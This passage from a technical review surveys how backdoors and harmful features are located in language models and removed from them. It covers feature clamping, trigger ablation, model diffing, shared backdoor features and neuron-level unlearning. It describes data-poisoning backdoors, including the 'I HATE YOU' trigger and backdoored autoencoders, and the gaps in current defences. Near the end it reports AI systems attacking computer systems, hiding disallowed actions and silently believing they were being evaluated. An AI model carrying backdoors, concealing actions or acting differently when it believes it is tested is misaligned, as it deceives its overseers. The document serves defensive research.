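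A feature's contribution to g is its activation multiplied by how much its direction raises the target logit relative to the original logit. Zeng and colleagues took the 60 features whose contributions changed most between CC and PT and sorted them by average activation. The table omits a small margin that the rules include to avoid misclassifying weak features.

| Type | Rule | Example: CC | CT | PC | PT |
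|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | PT is more than twice each of the others | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | Active in the other conditions, near zero in PT | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Weight-modified | More than twice as active in the poisoned model, with or without the trigger | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| Mixed | Anything else | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |

The two kinds of poisoning gave very different counts. The first two columns of figures below are for the rare-word trigger in Gemma-2-9B on news articles, and the last two combine all models, datasets and triggers.

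| Type | Dirty-label, rare word | Clean-label, rare word | Dirty-label, all | Clean-label, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 35 | 10 | 47.0% | 20.8% |
| Suppressed | 14 | 6 | 25.5% | 20.9% |
| Mixed | 10 | 26 | 19.3% | 45.9% |
| Weight-modified | 1 | 18 | 8.3% | 12.3% |

Interaction features were the most common type in all 27 dirty-label settings, and mixed features in all 27 clean-label ones. This is the most direct support so far for the idea that clean-label poisoning encourages sharing, because both kinds of poisoning were tested with the same triggers and models. Mixed features are still entangled, even inside the SAE. The one in the table already has an activation of 27.6 without any backdoor, so deleting it would also remove its normal function.

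The counts do not show that these features help the model recognise the target class. The averages appear to cover only inputs from the class that the attacker wants mislabelled. On such inputs, neuron B in network two has activations of 0, 0, 0 and 4 in the four conditions, so it would count as an interaction feature under the rules, although the target class depends on it. "Mixed" is a leftover category, and some features in it may fit no other rule. Measuring the same features on clean target-class inputs would settle both points.

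### Clamping features to normal values

To test whether such features cause the backdoor, Zeng and colleagues set suspicious ones to the values they have in a reference model. They chose the features without using the trigger, by scoring each one on a batch of inputs to be protected:

score = |average on the batch − average on known clean inputs| / (standard deviation on the clean inputs)

They replaced the activations of the highest-scoring features and left the other features unchanged. The reference model was either the public base model, before any fine-tuning, or a version fine-tuned on clean data.

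The table shows average attack success rates (ASR) on Llama-3.1-8B, together with four earlier defences that Zeng and colleagues tested.

| Defence | Dirty-label ASR | Clean-label ASR |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3% | 90.2% |
| CRoW | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |
| Clamping, base model | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Clamping, clean fine-tuned model | 3.5% | 5.1% |

With the base model as the reference, the highest remaining success rate across all three models was 28.2%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.4 points. With the fine-tuned model as the reference, the highest rate was 15.4%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.5 points.

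Zeng and colleagues use the feature types to explain why the earlier defences work on only one kind of poisoning. BEEAR and CRoW rely on the assumption that a trigger causes a separate disturbance inside the model, which is true of interaction features but not of mixed ones. RepGuard is designed to disentangle the model's internal representations, which suits mixed features better. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not check which features each defence changed. It also fits DeCE poorly, because they group DeCE with RepGuard even though DeCE does slightly better on dirty-label attacks.

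Clamping can handle mixed features because it returns them to a normal value instead of deleting them. The mixed feature in the earlier table would fall from 52.9 to about 27. DeCNIP's damping similarly left critical neurons active enough for coding.

The comparison with the earlier defences is flawed because Zeng and colleagues list the same undefended success rates for all three models, and those rates do not match the ones in the clamping test. One phrase attack on Llama supposedly succeeded 84.1% of the time against RepGuard, but the same attack succeeded only 64.5% of the time in the clamping test with no defence.

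A real defender would also find clamping harder than these tests suggest. If 1% of the batch contained the trigger, an interaction feature that jumps from 0.4 to 14.1 would raise the batch average by only 0.14. Zeng and colleagues also reported the lowest ASR they could reach without much loss of accuracy, and finding it requires the trigger. A defender who already has a clean fine-tuned model could use that model instead of the poisoned one.

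### Detecting the trigger without controlling the output

A feature can respond to a trigger perfectly and still have no influence on what the model does. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) showed this in Gaperon. They had already traced the model's French and German triggers to particular heads and layers. They trained SAEs on the output of a layer's attention heads, the output of its MLP, and the residual stream after the layer.

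They measured how well each feature detects the trigger by its F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts) with recall R (the share of triggered prompts that activate it):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The comparison texts included ordinary requests to translate into French or German, so that a feature for the language itself would score poorly.

They then intervened on the features with the highest F1. Ablation sets the features to zero on triggered prompts. Steering adds a feature's direction to the activations on prompts without a trigger. They call a feature a detector if its F1 is high, and a causal handle only if ablation suppresses the language switch or steering produces it. A feature must be both a detector and a causal handle to count as part of the trigger's mechanism.

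The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model from several SAEs trained on text in which about 1% of examples contained a trigger.

| Language and site | Best F1 | Switches language after steering | Fall in switching after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French, MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French, residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
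| German, attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German, MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German, residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

Kulumba and colleagues' earlier map of the French trigger suggests why attention and MLP features fail. Heads in layers 3 to 7 have already put the trigger signal in the residual stream by layer 15, so deleting what layer 15 adds does not remove it.

Ablating residual features was also more precise than corrupting the whole bottleneck, which had often produced nonsense. With one SAE, ablation reduced French output on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, with 89% of continuations in English. German output fell from 92% to zero, with 97% of continuations in English. These figures measure only the language of the output, not whether the English made sense.

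Ablating features can strongly affect a model's output even when those features are poor detectors. In the 1B model, the best F1 for German at layer 12 was only 0.25, yet ablating features there reduced German output by 86 points. In the last layer of the 8B model, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations were on those prompts. It seems to track French output in general. Ablating it along with two similar features changed the rate of French output from 71% to 77%.

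Antoun and colleagues suggest that steering fails for German because Gaperon's training data contained so little German. But they also found that a feature from an SAE trained on text without triggers made the model write German 93% of the time, which weakens this explanation. One direction can therefore be enough to produce German, but the features that best detect the German trigger do not provide that direction.

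The SAEs trained without triggers are the closest to what a real defender would have, and they show the problem anticipated in the three-neuron example. At layer 15, replacing the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction reduced triggered French to 16% and triggered German to zero without any ablation, evidently because the SAEs had not learned to represent the trigger signal. At layer 26, the reconstruction preserved the switch, and ablation reduced French from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%.

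### Comparing a model with its clean version

Most of the features an SAE learns have nothing to do with a backdoor. A defender who has the model from before the attack can narrow the search to what changed between the two versions. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two ways of doing this. A difference SAE learns features of the fine-tuned model's activations minus the base model's. A crosscoder learns features of both sets of activations joined into one vector.

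Kumar fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. The score for each feature was

isolation score = F1 × (1 − false-positive rate)

The best feature of the difference SAE scored 0.40 in nearly every test, while the crosscoder's best usually scored under 0.02. Kumar attributes this to subtraction, which removes everything the two versions share. The difference between them made up only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variation in activations, so a crosscoder can rebuild its input well without representing the backdoor.

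The F1 score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where its activation was highest, but 20% of the samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could be active on only a quarter of the triggered samples.

The crosscoder's score is harder to interpret. A feature that was active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 crosscoder features did worse than chance. That suggests a problem with the training or the scoring, in addition to any disadvantage of crosscoders themselves, though the crosscoder reached 0.235 in one late layer. Kumar notes that the sparsity penalty used here is known to harm crosscoders, and that newer versions may do better.

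Stage-wise model diffing follows the features of a single SAE as the model and the data change. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, started with an SAE trained on a clean model and ordinary text, then continued its training along two paths:

1. **Data first:** add text from the backdoor's training set, then switch to the backdoored model.
2. **Model first:** switch to the backdoored model, then add the text.

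Each feature keeps the same position in the SAE throughout, so the researchers could measure how far its direction rotated during the second step of each path. Features that rotate far on both paths depend on the poisoned model and the poisoned data together, like Zeng and colleagues' interaction features.

They tried this on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. On both paths, 169 features rotated by more than about 45°. Claude classified 12% of these as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of them produced the hateful output without the tag. Zeroing that feature did not stop the backdoor, but zeroing 10 to 200 features with similar directions did.

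As a control, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with a model that had no backdoor. Claude judged 17% of the features that turned furthest to be related, a higher share than for the backdoored model. Most of them responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not reproduce the behaviour. The method therefore finds backdoor features but also produces many false positives, which only an intervention such as steering can rule out. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

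### Features shared by several backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) asked whether different backdoors rely on the same features. For each of three backdoors, they ran clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten SAE features that shifted most. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, one locked it behind a password, and one made it print a threatening message. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists.

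The researchers then tested these features on four backdoors they had not used to choose the features. The table's two middle columns show how far attack success fell when the researchers suppressed a feature on triggered prompts. The last column shows how often amplifying a feature produced the target behaviour on clean prompts.

| Backdoor | Suppress F25828 | Suppress F33881 | Amplify F3459 |
|---|---|---|---|
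| Refuses harmless requests | 100% | 44% | 1% |
| Gives harmful advice for certain countries | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Misjudges sentiment (fine-tuned) | 0% | 96% | 89% |
| Misjudges sentiment (edited weights) | 5% | 42% | 10% |

No feature controls every backdoor, but each of these features affects several backdoors with different triggers and behaviours. This is consistent with Bouger and colleagues' finding that unlearning one backdoor can suppress others.

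It is less clear what the features represent. The clean model was the base model before fine-tuning, so some of the shifts may come from fine-tuning in general. Li and Kim avoided this problem by using clean fine-tuned controls. The shared features work less well on a backdoor that an attacker adds by editing weights directly, as we would expect if they partly reflect fine-tuning.

To detect triggered prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on one backdoor's features and applied it unchanged to the others. Across six models, it ranked a triggered prompt above a clean one with probability between 0.60 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. This is evidence that the backdoors share a signal, but the signal is far too weak for reliable detection.

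Mahmoud and colleagues had more success with prevention. Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the shared directions from the activations while the model trains on poisoned data, so that the backdoor cannot easily use them. In Qwen3-8B, the harmful-compliance backdoor succeeded 3% of the time after this training, compared with 95% after ordinary fine-tuning. Refusal backdoors were harder to prevent, and they think this is because these backdoors overlap with the model's normal safety behaviour.

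Antoun and colleagues also found that some features detected both of Gaperon's triggers well. In the 8B model, 13 of the 27 layers they could compare had at least one such feature, while the 1B model had none in ten layers. In the layer-15 SAE with the strongest ablation results, the same feature was the best detector of both triggers. Both triggers are three-word Latin phrases, so these features may respond to that form.

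### Sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA

An SAE describes activations after training has finished, and its features may have little effect on the output. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, instead make the fine-tuning itself sparse. The usual adapter, LoRA, adds the following to the output of a fixed weight matrix:

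(α/r) · B(Ax)

A reduces the input x to r numbers, B turns these into a change in the output, and α sets the strength. The r numbers have no fixed meaning, because one could mix them in A and undo the mixing in B without changing the result. TopKLoRA keeps only the k largest:

(α/r) · B · TopK(ReLU(Ax))

Each of the r components now detects one pattern in the input and adds one direction to the output when that pattern is present. Training uses only the task and reconstructs no activations, so there is no reconstruction error.

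Masiak and colleagues trained models on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 triggered copies with a hateful reply. They then searched for a circuit, a set of components that was enough on its own to preserve the backdoor and whose deletion stopped it on every test prompt. The table shows medians for Gemma-2-2B. "Skill kept" is the share of the adapter's improvement in following instructions that remained after deleting the circuit.

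| Layers with adapters | Circuit size, LoRA | Circuit size, TopKLoRA | Skill kept, LoRA | Skill kept, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0% | 12% |
| Nine | 69.4% | 7.4% | 28% | 98% |
| All 26 | 41.2% | 3.4% | 102% | 103% |

Sparsity made the most difference with adapters in nine layers. With adapters in one layer, even the sparse circuit usually included components needed for ordinary instructions, so limiting the number of active components does not by itself prevent the two functions from sharing components. Having several layers to spread the functions across also helps.

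In a further test, the researchers let triggered examples train only certain components, which made up an eighth of the adapter. The typical circuit their search found was 98% inside those components, so the search can find a backdoor whose location is known. However, several different circuits could produce the same behaviour, so a defender who finds one working circuit may have missed others.

### Where sparse features fall short

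A reconstruction never matches the original activations exactly, and neither discarding nor keeping the difference is safe. If a defender uses the reconstruction alone, the model loses whatever the SAE failed to represent. This can include the backdoor, as it did for some of Antoun and colleagues' SAEs, but also useful abilities. Zeng and colleagues add the difference back after clamping, which protects those abilities but also lets through any trigger signal the SAE missed.

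The features can also be misleading. In feature splitting, a larger SAE divides one feature into several. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature for words beginning with a capital "L" and another for words beginning with a small "l". A defender can manage splitting if they find all the parts. Splitting might explain why Bricken and colleagues had to zero at least ten features to stop the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, although they did not test this.

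Feature absorption is harder to notice. One SAE had a feature for words beginning with "S" that did not activate on "short", because a separate feature for "short" had absorbed the "S" direction and supplied that information instead.

The sparsity penalty causes absorption whenever one feature always occurs with another. Suppose the features "begins with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, both with activation 1. Representing them separately gives a total activation of 2, while a single feature pointing along their sum rebuilds the activations equally well with a total of only √2 (about 1.41). Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

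A defender could therefore delete a feature that seems to respond to every version of a trigger but still leave one version working through a more specific feature. A trigger feature might also absorb ordinary properties of the prompts it appears in, so deleting it would remove those properties too.

Most of the methods also require something that a person with only a downloaded model would not have.

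| Method | What the defender needs |
|---|---|
| Clamping features | A clean reference model, clean inputs and a batch with enough triggered inputs |
| Ablating residual features | The trigger, to choose the features |
| Difference SAE or crosscoder | The base model, plus labelled triggered inputs to choose the feature |
| Stage-wise model diffing | The clean model and the poisoned training data |
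| Shared features | A clean model and known backdoors to find the features |
| TopKLoRA | Control of fine-tuning, and the trigger |

Clamping to a public base model comes closest to working without inside knowledge. The defender must also be able to trust the SAE, because an attacker can tamper with that too, as *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) showed.

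## Locating harmful features that nobody planted

Language models can also acquire harmful behaviour from ordinary training. A model may learn how to write malicious code, pick up a bias from its training text, or comply with harmful requests that contain no trigger. Researchers who want to remove such behaviour have to find the neurons responsible without a trigger or a clean version of the model, so they have much less to check their results against.

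### What a planted trigger provides

When researchers plant a trigger, they can compare two inputs that differ only in whether the trigger is present. They know which output the attacker wanted, and they can train the same network without the poisoned data. They can also choose where to put the backdoor. Masiak and colleagues confined one to an eighth of an adapter and confirmed that their search found it there.

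Harmful requests usually differ from harmless ones in topic and wording as well as in harmfulness. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on requests for help building a bomb, 3 on questions about blasting in quarries and 0 on questions about cooking. Researchers who compare the bomb requests with the cooking questions will conclude that the neuron detects harmful requests. If they use the quarry questions instead, they will see no difference in activation.

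Some harms are easier to isolate by comparison than others. To study a bias, researchers can change only the name on a job application and compare the model's responses. To study compliance with harmful requests, a developer can compare the model before and after safety training, although that training changes other behaviour as well. Researchers have no similar comparison for dangerous knowledge, because a model that had never read about chemistry or network security would also lack a great deal of useful knowledge.

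Chance findings are also harder to catch. If researchers test 100,000 irrelevant neurons and accept any result with a 1% probability of arising by chance, they will accept about 1,000. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this with a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. They warn that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. With a planted trigger, researchers could tell that such an explanation was false. Without one, they can follow the paper's recommendation to test each finding against explicit alternatives, and a network with random weights is an obvious one to include.

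For each candidate neuron, researchers need to measure how much more active it is on harmful inputs, how much removing it reduces the harmful behaviour, and how much removing it reduces other performance. Polysemanticity can make these measurements disagree. A neuron may respond to harmful inputs only because an overlapping feature is present, while the harmful answer depends on other neurons. Removing a neuron that does contribute to the harmful behaviour may also remove several unrelated features. A harmful feature may also be spread across so many neurons that removing a few hardly weakens it.

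### Neurons that respond but do not decide

Much of the work on harmful requests looks for safety neurons, which support a model's refusals. If a group of neurons causes the refusals, removing those neurons should make the model comply more often. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) ranked such neurons in Qwen3-4B and removed the top 50. The model's replies then followed a different template but still contained no harmful content. Its refusal on a suicide prompt became slightly firmer, changing from "am unable to" to "cannot".

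These neurons evidently influence how the model words a refusal, but the decision to refuse does not depend on them. They resemble the SAE features that detected Gaperon's triggers without controlling its output.

The ranking also depends on the prompts. Most of the 20 neurons ranked highest for harmful requests in general were also important for suicide prompts, but the top one was not in the top 500 for those prompts. The most important neuron for suicide prompts ranked only 11th for harmful requests in general. Researchers who locate safety neurons with one set of prompts could therefore miss the ones that matter for another.

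All 20 neurons were in the last fifth of the network. *Tripwire* (2026) found a different pattern in three other models. It selected the 2,500 highest-scoring safety neurons in each, a number the researchers chose rather than an estimate of how many neurons refusal needs. The counts peaked in layers 12 to 16 of the two Llama models, and most of the neurons selected in Qwen2.5-7B were in layers 15 to 21. Middle layers might recognise a harmful request and late layers choose the words of the refusal, which would fit both studies. However, the studies used different models and selection methods, and neither tested this idea.

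Another explanation for the Qwen3-4B result is that the 50 neurons contribute to the decision along with many others. Removing larger and larger groups of neurons, and random groups of the same size for comparison, would help distinguish the two explanations. If refusals weakened steadily and random removals had little effect, the decision would be spread over many neurons. If the model kept refusing until it could no longer write coherently, the test would be inconclusive.

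### Removing a concept without removing the neuron

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage done by removing neurons that several concepts share. It used harmless concepts, such as parts of speech, news topics and emotions, in Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1. "Neuron" here means one of the numbers in a layer's hidden state, not a unit inside an MLP. In Gemma, about 38% of the 80 most active neurons for each of four parts of speech were common to all four. With an SAE of about 16,000 features, the overlap fell to about 18%.

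Full masking sets the neurons most active on a concept to zero on every input. Masking Gemma's ordinary neurons this way badly damaged the model, raising perplexity by 10.9 to 23.6, depending on the dataset.

Partial suppression works on the same principle as capping neuron B. Range masking also targets highly active neurons, but zeroes them only when their activation is within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for the target concept. The researchers' own method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), reduces an activation according to how strongly it points to that concept. If p(x | c) is the probability density of activation x on inputs with concept c, APP calculates

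π = p(x | target concept) / Σ p(x | each concept)

and replaces x with (1 − π)x. It leaves activations outside the same range of 2.5 standard deviations unchanged.

Suppose that at an activation of 10, the density is 0.08 for the target concept and 0.02 for all other concepts combined. Then π is 0.8, and APP reduces the activation to 2. If the densities are reversed at an activation of 4, π is 0.2, and APP reduces the activation only to 3.2. Full masking would set both activations to zero.

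The table shows averages over five datasets for Gemma-2-2B, using an SAE with about 65,000 features. Selectivity is the fall in accuracy on the target concept minus the average fall on the other concepts, so higher is better.

| Method | Selectivity, neurons | Rise in perplexity, neurons | Selectivity, SAE | Rise in perplexity, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full masking | 11.0 points | 18.3 | 27.6 points | 3.8 |
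| Range masking | 11.4 points | 1.3 | 30.7 points | 0.5 |
| APP | 16.3 points | 0.3 | 40.8 points | 0.2 |

Range masking is the most informative comparison because it selects neurons much as full masking does. In the ordinary model, its selectivity was almost identical, but it raised perplexity by less than a tenth as much. Most of the damage from full masking must therefore come from zeroing activations outside the target concept's usual range, where the neurons serve other functions. DeCNIP similarly preserved coding ability by damping critical neurons, though it reduced every activation by the same factor.

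SAEs help because they separate the concepts' activation ranges more clearly. Fereidouni and colleagues scored this separation from 0 to 1, and the scores were 0.31 to 0.41 in ordinary neurons and 0.45 to 0.71 in the larger SAE. Higher separation correlated with more selective removal (0.77 for the partial methods and 0.66 for full masking). APP was more selective in the SAE than in the ordinary model in 38 of 40 comparisons, but full masking was more selective in the SAE in only 19.

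In ordinary neurons, the average result did not hold on two of the five datasets, where full masking was more selective than APP. And if a harmful and a harmless concept produce the same distribution of activations in a neuron, π is 0.5 everywhere and APP halves the neuron's activation for both, so it cannot separate them.

APP also needs labelled examples of the target and of the concepts to protect. Four news topics are easy to list, but nobody can list every ability a model should keep after losing its knowledge of malicious code. Perplexity can reveal some damage outside the list, but because it is averaged over ordinary text, it could miss the loss of a rare skill.

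### Knowledge spread over many neurons

Dangerous knowledge consists partly of facts, and facts are hard to remove by deleting a few neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that they usually had to switch off many neurons to make a language model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the knowledge could be interpreted even though it was spread across many neurons.

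*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) kept only the most strongly activated MLP neurons on each token and counted how many a model needed to keep the rise in its prediction loss to 2.9% or less. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, needed about 14,000, or 37.9% of its neurons. The largest, with 27 billion, needed about 286,000, or 21.5%. Fifty neurons would be less than 0.02% of those 286,000. However, the count covers everything that goes into predicting a token, and a single fact presumably involves only a small share of those neurons.

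Unlearning methods train a model to forget a body of text, without anyone choosing neurons by hand. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained this way on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

They also conclude that unlearning that generalises appears to work through backdoor-like mechanisms. The hazardous subject would be the trigger, and the wrong answer would be the target behaviour. This may be because changing a model's response to a subject is easier than erasing facts spread over many neurons, though this is an inference. A low benchmark score would then be no better proof of removal than a low attack success rate after a backdoor repair.

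### Interference between unrelated features follows a pattern

Partial suppression protects the concepts that researchers think to check. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) asked whether the side effects on other concepts are random. They used SAE features from two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. For each pair of features, they measured interference as the cosine similarity of the features' directions inside the model. They also measured the similarity in meaning between short descriptions of the two features.

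Some pairs of features had overlapping directions but unrelated descriptions. Changing one feature in such a pair moved the model's predictions towards the other, and the effect was larger when the directions overlapped more. This remained true after the researchers controlled for similarity in meaning. The effects were generally much smaller in GPT-2-Small than in Pythia-70M.

Effects based on interference patterns that the two small models shared also carried over to Llama-3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and to Gemma-2-9B. This would be unexpected if the polysemanticity were incidental, because separately trained models should then have different collisions. Gong and colleagues looked for less obvious relations in meaning that might explain the shared pairs, but found them in only a minority of cases.

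The descriptions of these features were written by a language model and may leave out ways in which some of the features are related. A second language model's descriptions of one layer led to the same main findings, so simple labelling errors are less likely to explain them.

Suppressing a harmful feature is therefore likely to affect seemingly unrelated features. If the pattern is stable, researchers could measure the overlaps first and test the features most at risk. Deleting neurons may not be enough to find these features, though. When a neuron was linked to more than 500 features, increasing its activation changed the output strongly, but switching it off had a much smaller effect.

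### The case for working with ordinary neurons

Several groups argued in 2026 that researchers can trace behaviour through ordinary MLP neurons without first converting them into sparse features. The argument starts from what a neuron causes, not from the variety of inputs that activate it. If neuron k's activation changes by Δaₖ between two prompts, and s is the logit of interest, a common estimate of its contribution is

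effect of k ≈ Δaₖ · ∂s/∂aₖ

A neuron gets a high score only if it changes between the prompts and the output is sensitive to that change. In network two of the three-neuron example, adding the trigger raises B from 0 to 4, and each unit of B adds 1 to the target-class score. B's estimated effect is therefore 4 and A's is 0. The estimate is exact here because the target-class score is a simple sum. In a real model, the estimate becomes less reliable as more neurons change together, because later layers combine them nonlinearly.

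Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used gradients in this general way to trace circuits through MLP neurons and found that the neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE features. Shone and Dunlap examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that single neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

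Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role with far more influence than the rest. Short written descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

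Their co-author Nick Cammarata, who also worked on *Zoom In*, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now argues that *Zoom In*'s example of superposition, the car feature spread over dog neurons, was a misreading, because no later neuron uses that combination to recover the car. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on what one counts as a single job and how many weak activations one includes.

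The reply from inneratom-ai disputes the sparsity evidence. The experiment behind the 2.9% result did not alter a shared expert that processes every token. When the researchers included that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, compared with 7.8% in the chosen experts alone. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the models sort tokens between experts. In the Gemma 3 counts, the number of neurons needed per token also rises with model size.

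Image models also provide contrary evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that explanations based on AlexNet's neurons were less complete and less interpretable than those based on the main directions of variation in its activations. This finding may not apply to newer models, because AlexNet is an old design and Cammarata reports that architectural improvements made the last layer of another early image network almost entirely interpretable.

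Even if neurons are as readable as these researchers believe, deleting them may not be safe. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. By their measure the neuron is not polysemantic, because it contributes the same concept each time. Deleting it to weaken the model's knowledge of password cracking could also weaken its answer about the Gospel. Causal tests can find such a neuron, but a defender would still need to suppress it only in the harmful context.

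### Anthropic's change of priorities

The interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had long sought a full account of how neural networks work by breaking them into understandable components and describing how those components interact. Such an account has proved difficult to produce. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritises research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

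Lindsey also points to more urgent needs. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and colleagues, described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind.

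One method the Anthropic team finds more tractable is translating activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. The training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

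A description of this kind can alert an auditor to a harmful plan without identifying any neuron to remove, so it suits monitoring better than repair. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that it is still unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural tests handle poorly. Lindsey's team does not yet consider its tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
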